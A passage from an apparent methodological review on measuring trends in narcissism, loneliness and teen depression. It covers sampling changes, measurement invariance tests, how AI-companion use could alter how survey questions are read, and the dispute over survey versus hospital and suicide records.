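Part of the global decline probably comes from a changing mix of countries. North America supplied 80% of the samples collected up to 2008 but only 45% of the later ones. European students score between one and two points lower than US students, and Asian participants about two and a half points lower. If the rest of the world scores two points below North America, the shift would lower the global average by 0.7 points even if scores stayed the same in every country. Oberleiter and colleagues acknowledge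 that the shift may have made the global decline steeper. It cannot explain the whole decline, because scores also fell within Europe and within North America.

Among US students who took the 40-item version, scores fell by 0.053 points a year. Over 41 years this is about 2.2 points, or 0.32 SD using the SD from Twenge's samples. Adding American non-students doubled the rate of decline, to 0.108 points a year. But students made up 87% of those US samples up to 2008 and 72% afterwards, and older people score lower, so the steeper decline may partly reflect the ages of the people tested. The figure for students is therefore the one to compare with the earlier American studies.

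When the team let the trend line bend, the best fit for US students was almost flat from 1982 to 2017, then fell by 0.91 points a year until 2022. The overall figure for students is therefore misleading, because it suggests a gentle fall over four decades. At the later rate, the average would drop about 4.5 points, or two-thirds of an SD, in five years, which would be remarkably fast for a personality trait. The pandemic might have contributed, but it would also be sensible to check whether psychologists had started recruiting different kinds of students.

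The team also fitted separate lines to the years before and after 2008, and found clear declines in the later period. This does not show that scores began to fall in 2008, because a straight line fitted to the years from 2008 to 2023 would slope downwards even if the whole fall had happened after 2017.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Nobody in this dispute now argues that US students became steadily more narcissistic from the 1980s to the present. Twenge's own team found that scores had returned to their old level by 2013, and later data suggest a further decline. The two sides also agree that average scores at Davis rose between 2002 and 2007, and this rise is hard to dismiss.

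Oberleiter's and Twenge's teams still disagree about whether US students in general became more narcissistic before 2008. Oberleiter's team calls the early US trends trivial. Its estimates for the period up to 2008 range from a fall of 0.012 points a year to a rise of 0.042. The largest rise would total 1.1 points (0.16 SD) between 1982 and 2008, compared with the 1.6 points (0.24 SD) that Twenge's team reported. At their closest, the two teams are half a point apart on a 40-point scale. The choice of samples could easily produce a gap of that size. Oberleiter's team accepted students from any US college and adjusted for age and sex, but not for campus. Twenge's team had narrower rules for including samples and analysed its two most heavily sampled campuses separately.

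It is also unclear when the decline began. Scores at Davis began to fall around 2008, whereas Oberleiter's best-fitting line for US students bends in 2017. Davis may have been ahead of other colleges, or the national series may be too noisy to show when the decline began. More convenience samples are unlikely to resolve this. It would take repeated testing at a properly chosen set of colleges, which nobody can now do for the 1980s.

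### Choosing samples for a study of companions

Researchers studying AI companions will be looking for smaller changes than these. In a loneliness survey, one site might score 0.29 SD below the others, the same gap as between Davis and Illinois. If that site's share of the sample grew by 20 percentage points between waves, the average would fall by 0.06 SD. A shift in the mix of sites could therefore cancel a population effect of the size worked out earlier.

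The best protection is a fixed sampling frame, the list or area from which researchers draw participants. A survey of teenagers might use a register of all secondary schools in a country, choose schools from it in the same way each time, and question pupils of the same ages in the same month. Researchers should avoid changes like Common Sense Media's, which altered the age ranges between rounds of its media census. If a change is unavoidable, they should run the old and new versions side by side in one year. If the old version gave an average loneliness score of 42 and the new one gave 40, they would know that about 2 points of any later fall came from the new procedure. Keeping half the schools from one wave to the next also helps, because researchers can check whether scores changed within those schools.

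Researchers should select people from the sampling frame at random. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can correct for deliberately oversampling some groups. They also need to track who refuses, because a falling response rate can make a fresh sample look less lonely, just as dropouts can in a panel. Weighting by age, sex and region will correct this bias only to the extent that those characteristics predict loneliness.

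Volunteers cause the same problem as the changing campuses. Suppose an app's early users are very lonely, with an average score of 50, and the people who join later out of curiosity average 40. If the early type falls from 80% of users to 40%, average loneliness falls from 48 to 44 although nobody has become less lonely. The company could publish this accurate figure, and readers would probably take it as evidence that the app works. A rule change can also alter the mix of users overnight. If the sale of Character.AI goes through on the announced terms, under-18s will lose their accounts, and a survey of the app's users before and after the sale would compare different age groups.

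App reviews are even worse samples. People who feel strongly about a companion are more likely to review it than people who gradually lose interest, and people who have never used one have no reason to write a review. Researchers can learn from reviews about harms they had not thought of, such as distress after an update changes a character's personality, but reviews cannot show how common those harms are or whether the population has changed.

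A study also needs measurements from before companions became common, preferably from several years. Researchers can't tell from a single early wave whether loneliness was already rising, and an unusual sample in that wave would distort every later comparison, as the 119 students at South Alabama could have done. It is too late to collect a baseline for most adults in countries where use is widespread. Researchers starting now would do better to add questions about companions to a long-running survey that already measures loneliness, and to keep its loneliness questions even if they would have preferred others. They can still collect their own baseline where use is low, for instance among younger children or in countries where few people have tried a companion.

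They should also decide in advance which years to compare and publish the average for every year, including those they don't plan to emphasise. With only two waves, a rise followed by an equal fall looks like no change.

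## Testing whether questions keep the same meaning across years

Even with well-matched samples, a survey can show a false trend if people in 2030 understand a question differently from people in 2020. Researchers can test whether questions keep the same meaning, a property called measurement invariance, when a questionnaire asks about one trait in several ways. If only one question changes meaning, the answers to it will no longer correlate with the answers to the others as they did before.

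### The model behind the test

The test starts from a simple model of how people answer:

item = intercept + loading × trait + error

A survey might measure loneliness by asking "How often do you feel left out?" The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra standard deviation of loneliness. The intercept is the average answer among people at a fixed level of loneliness, usually the average level in the first year. The error is everything else that affects someone's answer, such as missing a party last weekend.

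Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every year | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | No numbers yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait goes with other things, such as hours of companion use |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average level of the trait |
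| Strict | The amount of error as well | The spread of raw scores, and the share of people above a cut-off |

Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Errors cancel out across a large group, which leaves

average answer = intercept + loading × average trait

With a loading of 0.7, a rise of 0.07 in the average answer could mean either that loneliness rose by 0.1 SD (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07) or that loneliness stayed the same and the intercept rose by 0.07. We can't tell which from this question alone.

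To run the test, researchers fit the model to all the years together. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between years, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts. If the model fits the data clearly worse after one of these steps, at least one question has drifted. Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as clearly worse, usually by setting a limit on how much a fit index may worsen or how far a single intercept may move.

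Researchers can keep a questionnaire even if a few questions fail invariance tests. Under partial invariance, they let those questions have different intercepts or loadings in different years and estimate the trend from the questions that stayed the same, called anchor items. If they also report the uncorrected trend, readers can see how much the correction changed it.

### How far one question can move the average

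Suppose a loneliness questionnaire has six items, each with a loading of 0.7 and a variance of 1. Loneliness does not change between 2026 and 2030, but one item's intercept rises by 0.3. The average of the six answers then rises by 0.3 / 6 = 0.05.

To turn this into a standardised difference, we need the SD of the six-item average. The trait contributes 0.7² = 0.49 to its variance. The errors, which partly cancel, contribute (1 − 0.49) / 6 = 0.085. The SD is therefore √0.575, or about 0.76, and

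d = 0.05 / 0.76 ≈ 0.07.

Nobody has become lonelier, yet the survey shows a rise slightly larger than the population effect of 0.06 SD worked out earlier for companions.

This kind of drift is easy to detect. With 4,360 people per wave, the change in an item's average has a sampling error of about 0.02, so a jump of 0.3 in one item while the other five stayed the same would be obvious. After letting that item's intercept differ between waves, researchers would correctly estimate that loneliness had not changed.

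The correction assumes that the five items that agree kept their meaning. The same answers could have come from a rise in loneliness of 0.43 SD, which would raise every item by 0.3, combined with a fall of 0.3 in the intercepts of those five items. That explanation is far-fetched when five items agree and one does not. If three items had risen and three had stayed level, it would be much harder to tell which three had kept their meaning.

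### Drift in the narcissism questions

Wetzel and colleagues ran the first such test of the NPI across generations of students. They could use only 32 of its 40 items because the students tested in 1992 had not received the other eight. They first constrained all loadings and intercepts to be equal across the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, then freed those that differed by more than a set amount.

Four of the 32 items changed in meaning over time. The largest change was in an item that asks students to choose between "I think I am a special person" and a statement that they are no better or worse than most people. Students in the 1990s were more likely to call themselves special than later students with the same overall level of narcissism. A researcher who relied on this item alone would therefore have overestimated any decline in narcissism.

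Some of the questions had changed their meaning, but this biased scores on the whole test by only 0.05 SD. Correcting for the bias changed the estimated decline between the 1990s and the 2010s from 0.25 to 0.27 SD, so the changes in meaning did not create or reverse the trend.

The results for the components of narcissism were less robust. The correction reduced the decline in leadership from 0.30 to 0.20 SD and increased the decline in vanity from 0.09 to 0.16 SD. Among students who were not Asian, it reduced the decline in vanity from 0.29 to 0.08 SD, and the decline was no longer statistically significant. A total score can be nearly unbiased even when the scores for its parts are biased, so researchers who report on parts of a scale need to test each part separately.

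The drift may have been between campuses rather than decades. All four drifting items worked differently for the 1990s students, who all attended Berkeley, than for everyone else, and Berkeley students may have read "special person" differently from students at Davis and Illinois. The size of the corrected decline also depends on how researchers group the years. When Wetzel and colleagues compared single years, they had to free 16 loadings and intercepts, and no year was more than 0.17 SD below 1992. They caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable because each freed different items.

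A bias of 0.05 SD hardly matters in a dispute about a decline of 0.27 SD, but it would be a serious problem in a search for a population effect of 0.06 SD.

### Depression questions in Norway and Finland

Teenagers may have become more willing to report symptoms of depression, or quicker to treat ordinary low moods as symptoms. *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway* (Nilsen, Stormark and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such changes could explain the rise in Norwegian teenagers' depression scores. The study used 560,712 responses to Ungdata, a national survey that pupils complete in class. For its six depression items, pupils rate how much in the past week they felt that everything was a struggle, slept badly, felt unhappy or depressed, felt hopeless about the future, felt tense, and worried too much.

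The team compared all ten years, first for boys and girls of all ages and then within each age group. Pupils chose from four options, so the team also had to check the thresholds, the points on the underlying scale at which people move from one option to the next. With all ages together, the questionnaire passed for both sexes. Within age groups, only two items drifted. At the same level of depression, girls aged 15 became slightly more likely to report worrying, and the item on tension drifted among boys aged 14 to 16.

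Correcting for this drift changed the estimates by 0.01 to 0.03 SD, much less than the rise itself. Between 2014 and 2019, scores went up by 0.14 to 0.29 SD among girls, depending on their age, and by about 0.2 SD among boys, whose scores had fallen earlier in the decade. The 2010 survey had listed the answer options in the opposite order, but the team reached the same conclusion when they left that year out.

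Comparisons between ages were less safe than comparisons between years. At the same level of depression, older girls were less likely than younger ones to report feeling unhappy and, in most years, less likely to report sleeping badly. Ignoring this understated the gap between the youngest and oldest girls by about 0.14 SD. The problem stayed much the same from year to year, so it barely affected the trend, but it would affect a panel that followed children as they grew up. *The Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire from adolescence to emerging adulthood* tested a 13-item depression questionnaire in a panel of 7,364 people in south-west England. The questionnaire reached strict invariance from ages 14 to 26, but scalar invariance was in doubt once the analysis included ages 11 and 13. In a panel that starts with 11-year-olds, a change in how they read the questions could therefore look like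 a change in mood.

Few researchers check whether questions have kept the same meaning. Nilsen and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of trends in adolescent depression and related symptoms published since 2017. Eleven discussed whether reporting might have changed, but only two tested for invariance across time. One of the two, a British study of four birth cohorts that relied on parents' reports, found partial invariance and concluded that changed reporting could not explain the rise in emotional symptoms.

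The other was Finnish, and there the correction made the rise in symptoms steeper. In *Cross-country comparisons of trends in adolescent psychosomatic symptoms*, Hagquist, Due and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 116,531 pupils in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden between 1994 and 2014, and identified a translation as the likely source of the problem. The questionnaire covered eight complaints, including headaches, dizziness and "feeling low", but the Finnish version asked about feeling depressed instead. Finnish pupils in 2014 reported this less often than pupils with the same overall symptoms had in 1994, perhaps because the Finnish word had come to suggest an illness. Most critics of the depression trend suspect a drift in the opposite direction.

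On the original scale, the share of 15-year-old girls with many symptoms rose by 11 percentage points in Finland and 15 in Sweden. After the team dropped the faulty item and merged some of the answer options, the rise was 13 points in both countries. The item seems to have mattered more than the options, since dropping it alone cut the gap in average symptoms between Swedish and Finnish girls in 2014 from 0.30 to 0.20 SD, while merging the options alone barely changed the gap. A survey about AI companions in several countries could easily repeat this mistake, because "companion" can mean a friend, a partner or a carer and may not have an exact equivalent in another language.

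### Changes that the tests miss

The most serious gap in these tests is that they cannot detect a drift shared by every item. If all six intercepts in the earlier example rose by 0.05, the average score would again rise by 0.07 SD. Because the items would rise together, the whole rise would appear in the model as an increase in loneliness. A successful campaign to make people more open about loneliness could have this effect. Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected an equal change across all their items. Their result is good evidence that Norwegian teenagers did not reinterpret particular symptoms, but weaker evidence that they did not become more willing to report distress in general.

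Answers to one item can also change relative to the others because the world has changed. If phones keep teenagers awake, more of them will report sleeping badly at the same level of depression, even if they understand the question as teenagers did ten years earlier. This would look like drift, and correcting for it would remove a real change. The danger is greater with AI companions. Suppose they give people someone to talk to but leave them feeling just as left out. Only the item about talking would improve, and a researcher who let its intercept vary between years would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. Publishing the average for every item, alongside the corrected and uncorrected totals, lets readers judge whether the correction has removed a real change.

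Very short scales make invariance hard to test. A single item can't be compared with any others. With three items, a one-trait model will fit almost any set of answers from a single year, so there is no real check of configural invariance. If one of the three drifts, only two anchors remain. Studies of companions often use scales this short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured loneliness among Character.AI users with the single item "I feel lonely". *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) and *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* both used three-item versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire available in several lengths. Short scales are sensible when space is limited, but the extra items are worth including in a survey that measures a trend over several years.

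### Whether a chatbot counts as someone to talk to

One of the three UCLA items asks how often people feel they lack companionship. In 2018 the UK's Office for National Statistics interviewed 63 people aged 10 to 24 about how they understood this and similar questions. Some took a companion to be any friend or relative, while others thought of a romantic partner or a pet. Disabled interviewees mentioned paid carers, and one objected that carers should not count. An 18-year-old laughed at the word because people her age would never use it.

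For children aged 10 to 15, the statisticians had replaced the item with "How often do you feel that you have no one to talk to?", which interviewees found easier to understand. This was an improvement in 2018, but it may now be the more ambiguous of the two because chatbots are in common use. One 12-year-old thought it was about people he could trust with private matters, while a 14-year-old thought it was just about how often there were people around to talk to. A 19-year-old, explaining what companionship meant, said it "doesn't really matter who they are". A child who confides in a chatbot every evening could reasonably answer either way.

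Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* drew on diaries, interviews and focus groups with people who use chatbots for reflection. The participants knew that the chatbot was not "real" but regarded the feelings it produced in them as genuine. Someone with that view might say that they have someone to talk to, or that they have no one and use a chatbot for that reason. We therefore can't settle how users would interpret the question by assuming that they are confused about what they are talking to.

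A modest change in how users answer could hide a population effect. Suppose 30% of a population use companions and a third of those users begin to count the chatbot as someone to talk to. Then 10% of the population answer the item one step lower, such as "some of the time" instead of "often". If the item has an SD of 0.7 points, its average falls by 0.1 points, or 0.14 SD. On a three-item scale with loadings of 0.7, the total score falls by about 0.06 SD. That would cancel out a real rise in loneliness of the size worked out earlier, and the survey would show no change.

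The same problem can arise within a randomised trial, because only the participants given a companion can count it when they answer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used the full 20-item UCLA scale and also measured the desire to connect with items such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now". After chatting with a companion, one participant might disagree with this item because the conversation had met that need, while another might agree because it had reminded them that they wanted to talk to a person.

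Whether such an answer is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a chatbot makes people feel less lonely, their loneliness has fallen, and "How often do you feel lonely?" should record that. But if the researcher wants to know whether people have human support, an answer that counts the chatbot is wrong. Several recent studies avoid the ambiguity by naming the source of support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked Character.AI users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. *Living with AI Companions* included the statement "There are people who give me support and encouragement".

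Other researchers have adapted questions about human support to refer to AI. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* used the statement "This AI assistant provides me with encouragement and emotional support". It resembles the statement about people, but equal scores on the two would not show equal support. A friend's support may include a lift to hospital or come with an expectation of help in return.

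Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, measured support from chatbots and support from people on separate scales. Among 1,200 Chinese students surveyed three times, those who felt supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely eight weeks later, but only if they also had strong support from people. A single question about "support" would not have revealed this difference. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that chatbots reduced loneliness.

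### New scales of attachment to AI

Psychologists have also begun to write questionnaires about people's relationships with AI. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) describes one that measures attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI, two concepts borrowed from research on human relationships. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed another in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People with higher scores tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but they also tended to report more positive emotion and greater satisfaction with life, so a high score is not by itself evidence of harm.

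These scales are not interchangeable. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduced a measure of emotional bonds with AI that correlates at 0.54 with attachment anxiety towards AI, so the two share about 29% of their variation. A survey that switched from one to the other between waves could not measure a trend between those waves. *Development and Validation of a Measurement Toolkit for Emotional and Relational Engagement*, which drew on 1,406 students in Shanghai, uses separate scales for how people use AI, what they think is unique about talking to it and how attached they feel.

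Some scale developers have tested invariance between groups. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) report in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* that their five-item scale, tested on 5,855 people, works equally well across sexes and stages of schooling. Invariance across years may be harder to achieve because the product keeps changing. Someone rating their attachment to "my AI" in 2026 may have a text chatbot in mind, while someone in 2030 may be thinking of a voice that remembers years of conversations.

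Scales of attachment to AI companions are useful for studying users, but they cannot measure a population effect. People who have never used a companion have no relationship to rate, and there are no scores from before companions existed. The main outcome has to be something everyone can report, such as loneliness or time spent with friends.

### Writing questions for a companion survey

A long-running survey that keeps its old questions word for word can still add new ones that separate people from AI. The new questions should come after the old ones, so that mentioning chatbots does not influence the earlier answers. These are possible pairs:

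| Existing question | Added question about people | Added question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you feel that you have no one to talk to? | In the past two weeks, how often did you feel that you had no person to talk to? Please do not count AI chatbots. | In the past two weeks, how often did you talk to an AI chatbot because you wanted company? |
| How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | In the past two weeks, how often did you wish for closer relationships with other people? | In the past two weeks, how often did an AI chatbot give you a sense of companionship? |
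| There are people who give me support and encouragement. | Already specific | An AI chatbot gives me support and encouragement. |

The added questions specify two weeks because a vague period causes problems. One boy in the British interviews tried to remember back to his first years at school. The questions also need an option for people who do not use chatbots.

Researchers can measure how much the meaning of the old wording has shifted by giving it to a random half of the sample, giving the other half the version that excludes chatbots, and comparing the average answers. Detecting the 0.14 SD difference in the earlier example would take about 770 people per version. Repeating the experiment in each wave would show whether more people were counting chatbots in their answers.

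The survey also needs anchor items whose meaning chatbots are unlikely to change, and the researchers should name them before seeing the data. "How often do you feel left out?" is a good candidate, because the young people interviewed in Britain mostly took it to mean exclusion from activities or conversations with others. "How often do you feel isolated?" is riskier, because some of them wondered whether they counted as isolated if they could reach someone by phone. Three or four anchors would be much safer than one. A question about how often people met friends last week would add a check that depends less on feelings.

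Researchers can use cognitive interviews to learn how people read the questions. In these interviews, someone answers a survey question and then explains what they thought it meant and whom they had in mind. The British interviews are a good model, but a new round should include heavy users of companions, occasional users and people who have never tried one. It should also include adults over 24, who may be less inclined to count a chatbot when they answer. Repeating the interviews every few years would reveal new interpretations that researchers had not thought to test for.

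Vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people, can help detect the shared drift that an invariance test misses. Respondents might read that Maya lives alone, sees friends once a month and phones her sister on Sundays, and then rate how lonely she is. Maya's circumstances never change, so if her average rating rises from 5 to 6 out of 10 between 2026 and 2030, people have probably become readier to call the same life lonely. If their ratings of their own loneliness rose by the same amount, there would be reason to doubt that they had become lonelier. The method assumes that people judge Maya by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they picture her life in the same way in both years. The second assumption could fail if readers in 2030 assume that Maya also talks to a chatbot. Researchers could test how much difference respondents think a chatbot makes by giving a random third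 of them the original vignette, a third a version in which Maya talks to a chatbot every evening, and a third a version in which she never does.

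## Checking whether a measured rise is real: the dispute over teen depression

Invariance tests and vignettes both rely on people's answers. Researchers can also compare those answers with hospital records and death certificates, which are less sensitive to how people describe their feelings. Both sides of the dispute over teen depression have tried this, but the comparison is difficult because doctors also change what they ask about and write down.

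### The evidence for a rise

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US government survey, asks teenagers about symptoms instead of relying on a doctor's diagnosis. It counts a teenager as having had a major depressive episode if, for at least two weeks in the past year, they felt depressed or lost interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, and also had problems with things like sleep, appetite or concentration. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had an episode rose from 8.7% in 2005 to 13.2% in 2017.

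School surveys also show a rise. In *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* (2018), Twenge and her colleagues found that depressive symptoms increased between 2010 and 2015, especially among girls, in two national surveys with 506,820 participants. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and her colleagues, who doubt that smartphones are enough to explain the rise, also found one in Monitoring the Future, a survey that has asked the same questions about depressive symptoms since 1991. Public Health Post's *Depression During Development* reports that symptoms began to climb around 2012.

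In *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic*, Haidt cites the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a survey of US high-school students held every two years. The share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, and the share who had seriously considered suicide rose from 19% to 30%.

Rausch and Haidt (2024), in *The Evidence*, accept that changing attitudes to mental health explain part of the measured rise in teen depression, but argue that self-harm and suicide rose too. Rausch reports in *The Girls Are Not Alright*, an article in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, that US hospital admissions for self-harm rose by 518% among girls aged 10 to 14 between 2007–08 and 2021, and by 91% among girls aged 15 to 19.

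*Suicide and Homicide Death Rates Among Youth and Young Adults Aged 10–24* (Curtin and Garnett, 2023) reports that suicide rates also rose. At ages 10 to 14 the rate tripled, from 0.9 per 100,000 in 2007 to 2.9 in 2018. At ages 15 to 19 it rose from 7.5 in 2009 to 11.8 in 2017. The size of the increase depends on the starting year, as it did for narcissism. The younger group's rate was 1.3 in 2001, so from 2001 to 2018 it slightly more than doubled.

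Keyes and her colleagues argue that the increases are real because surveys and records agree. But suicide rates began rising in 2007 and 2009, several years before the symptoms in Monitoring the Future. The deaths support the claim that young Americans' mental health got worse, but not that the decline began suddenly in 2012.

### The improvement since 2021

Teen depression in the United States has since fallen. *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* (Panchal, 2026) reports that 21% of 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in 2021 and 15% did in 2024. SAMHSA (2026), the agency that runs the national survey, puts the figure at 15.1% for 2025. Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts also became less common between 2021 and 2025.

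The improvement in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey was smaller. The share of students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness fell from 42% in 2021 to 40% in 2023, but it had been 30% in 2013. Some newer state results also show improvement. About a quarter of Vermont's high-school students reported poor mental health in 2025, down from a third in 2023, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *New Data Shows Promising Trends in Youth Mental Health and Substance Use* (2026). Maine CDC and New Hampshire DHHS also report improvements, but these three small New England states may not be typical of the country.

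The national survey shows a fall in teen depression since 2021, but we can't use it to determine whether depression has returned to its level before the pandemic. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) explains that since 2021 people have been able to answer the survey online as well as in person, and the report's trends start in that year. Teenagers may admit to more, or less, on a website than with an interviewer in the house. We therefore can't conclude that depression is still slightly above its 2017 level by comparing the current figure of 15.1% with the 2017 figure of 13.2%.

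Panchal reports that adolescent suicides peaked at 1,750 in 2018 and declined to 1,478 in 2024. Reported sadness peaked later, in 2021. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, compares 2021 with 2024 in *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* and finds that rates fell among boys and young men but did not change significantly among girls.

### Openness and prevalence inflation

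The simplest sceptical explanation for the rise is that teenagers have become more willing to admit to symptoms. People used to hide them. The economists Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2023), in *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, cite research that compared people's survey answers with their medical records. Respondents left out mental health diagnoses 36% of the time, but rarely left out diabetes or high blood pressure.

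Suppose that 15% of teenagers have depression and 36% of those conceal it. A survey would measure a rate of 9.6%. If the share who conceal it fell to 20%, the survey would measure 12%, a rise of a quarter, even though the true rate had not changed. A rise of that size would account for about half of the national survey's rise between 2005 and 2017.

Many teenagers are still reluctant to answer questions about self-harm. In 2025 SAMHSA asked for the first time about self-harm without suicidal intent. Of 12- to 17-year-olds, 11.2% said they had done it in the past year, 5.6% did not want to say and 2.9% were unsure. If half of those who did not want to say had harmed themselves, and teenagers like them said so in a later survey, the reported rate would rise to 14% with no change in behaviour.

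Twenge replied in After Babel that she knew of no study showing that teenagers had become more willing to report depression. That is a fair challenge to people who treat greater openness as an established fact. But the lack of such studies doesn't show that openness stayed the same, and the Norwegian invariance study could not rule out a general increase either. To test for one, researchers would have to compare teenagers' answers with records or clinical interviews in several different years.

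In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed a more complicated explanation, the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They suggest that mental health awareness campaigns have contributed to the rise in reported problems. Some people recognise symptoms they would previously have missed, which makes reporting more accurate. Others start to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder, which can make the distress worse. For example, a student who is nervous at parties might decide that she has an anxiety disorder, stop going, and become more anxious as a result.

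By the end of this process, the student really is more anxious. Evidence of real suffering therefore counts against the idea that only the labels changed, but not against the whole hypothesis. The timing is compatible with the hypothesis. The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness* notes that awareness has increased dramatically over two decades, while the share of British children and young people with a probable disorder has risen from roughly one in ten to one in five. But many other things changed in that time, and Foulkes and Andrews presented their idea as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

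### Screening and coding in New Jersey

Recorded cases can rise even if patients say what they would have said before. In August 2011, new US guidelines recommended that doctors screen women and girls aged 12 and over for depression every year. Insurers had to cover the screening in full in plan years starting from August 2012. Most depression questionnaires ask about suicidal thoughts, so more screening should lead to more diagnoses and more hospital referrals from about 2012, especially among girls. Twenge and Haidt describe a very similar pattern.

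Hospitals also changed how they coded diagnoses. In October 2015 they adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnostic codes. At first, its instructions barred hospitals from recording suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) alongside a main diagnosis such as depression. The bodies responsible decided this rule was an error, and from October 2016 they told hospitals to record both. Hospitals had a financial reason to comply, because insurers often pay more for patients with additional diagnoses.

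Corredor-Waldron and Currie examined the effects in records of all hospital and emergency visits by 10- to 18-year-olds in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019, leaving out pregnancy and childbirth. Suicide-related visits rose from 50.3 per 10,000 teenagers in 2014–15 to 75.6 in 2018–19. Codes for suicidal ideation accounted for 24.9 of the 25.3 extra visits. Visits for self-harm, including suicide attempts, hardly changed, and the number of suicides hardly changed either. Standard classifications put ideation and self-harm in the same category, so a researcher who used that category would have reported a 50% increase in suicidal behaviour.

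The details fit a change in coding. Ideation codes jumped after the new instruction of October 2016, not after the switch to the new edition a year earlier. They did not increase among uninsured patients, a small but useful comparison group. Hospitals often write off these patients' bills, so they have little to gain from recording extra diagnoses. The earlier increase fits the screening guidance, since ideation diagnoses rose more among girls than among boys from 2012 on.

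A study from South Carolina, which Corredor-Waldron and Currie also describe, shows how payment rules can affect diagnoses. The state moved children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, into plans that had financial reasons to screen them and identify chronic conditions. Counties made the switch at different times. Among about 210,000 children, diagnoses of both depression and asthma rose after the switch, presumably because the new plans were finding more of the existing illness.

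New Jersey is a poor place to test the national claim, however, because teen suicides rose across the United States but not there. The state has one of the lowest rates in the country, possibly because of its strict gun laws. Corredor-Waldron stressed to NC State (2023) that the data came from one state. Her study shows that changes in screening and coding can produce a large rise in recorded cases, but not that they produced the national rise in self-harm. Hospital billing instructions also cannot affect how teenagers answer school surveys.

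### Hospital admissions in other places

Rausch argues that admissions are harder to inflate than emergency visits because a clinician has to approve each one and beds are scarce. He also points out that admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 19 rose faster before the coding changes than after, by an average of 2,224 girls a year from 2010 to 2015 and 614 a year from 2016 to 2020.

This timing is a weaker argument than it looks. The 2016 coding change mainly affected ideation, and we would expect an early rise from the screening guidance. The series for girls aged 10 to 14 also has no data for 2009 to 2012, so we can't tell from it when their admissions began to climb.

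Rausch's comparisons between groups are more convincing. The screening guidance covered adult women too, yet self-harm admissions among women over 30 have declined since 2010. Self-harm also rose among girls in Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, where Rausch found no similar changes in screening or insurance, so American rules cannot explain the rises there. A shift in attitudes might still explain them if it made girls or their parents more willing to seek hospital care. Rausch doubts that stigma could have fallen so quickly in so many countries at once, but English-speaking countries share a lot of media, so it isn't impossible.

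The flat trend in New Jersey and the 518% national increase describe different groups, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The national figure is for girls aged 10 to 14, who started from a very low rate, whereas the New Jersey figure combines both sexes up to age 18. A steep rise among the youngest girls could barely change the combined figure. Self-harm may also have risen less in New Jersey than elsewhere, as suicide did.

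### Countries where the measures disagree

The OECD's *Trends and patterns in the mental health status of children* compares surveys, hospital admissions and deaths across mostly rich countries. The share of 15-year-olds who felt low more than once a week rose from 20.5% in 2014 to 32.5% in 2022, an increase of more than half. In the 13 countries that supplied hospital data, self-harm admissions among girls under 18 rose by 29% between 2015 and 2023. Youth suicide had not risen by 2020, the latest year available. The countries and ages differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the increase is smaller in the hospital and death records than in the surveys.

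In *Teen Girls' Suicide Rates Are Rising In Many Countries Around The World*, Twenge objects that figures combining both sexes hide what happened to girls. She also criticises using modelled estimates of suicide where countries have counts of deaths. Based on registered deaths, suicide rates among girls and young women in Northern Europe rose by around 50% between 2010–14 and 2020–22. They also rose in Western Europe and among teenage girls in Southern Europe, but not in Central and Eastern Europe. Many European countries saw no increase among boys and young men. Twenge is right that the sexes need separate analysis, but the later period coincides with the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came before the pandemic.

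The OECD found that young people's mental health had improved slightly in national surveys in Japan and South Korea, but suicide rates among girls rose in both countries. Twenge reports that the rate among South Korean girls was 71% higher in 2023 than in 2010. Among Japanese middle-school girls, it rose from about 1 per 100,000 around 2015 to 7 in 2024. The surveys cover different periods from the suicide figures, since the Japanese survey comparison covers only 2019 and 2022 and the Korean one ends in 2020. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the surveys would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at the suicide rates.

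The suicide rate is a poor measure of how common depression is. In the United States in 2024, there was about one adolescent suicide for every 2,600 adolescents who reported a depressive episode. Better treatment or a change in access to guns can change the number of deaths without changing the number of depressed teenagers. Suicide statistics also depend on officials' judgement of what the dead person intended, which is especially difficult to determine after a drug overdose. If officials became more willing to record such deaths as suicides, the suicide rate would rise even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

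### What each explanation predicts

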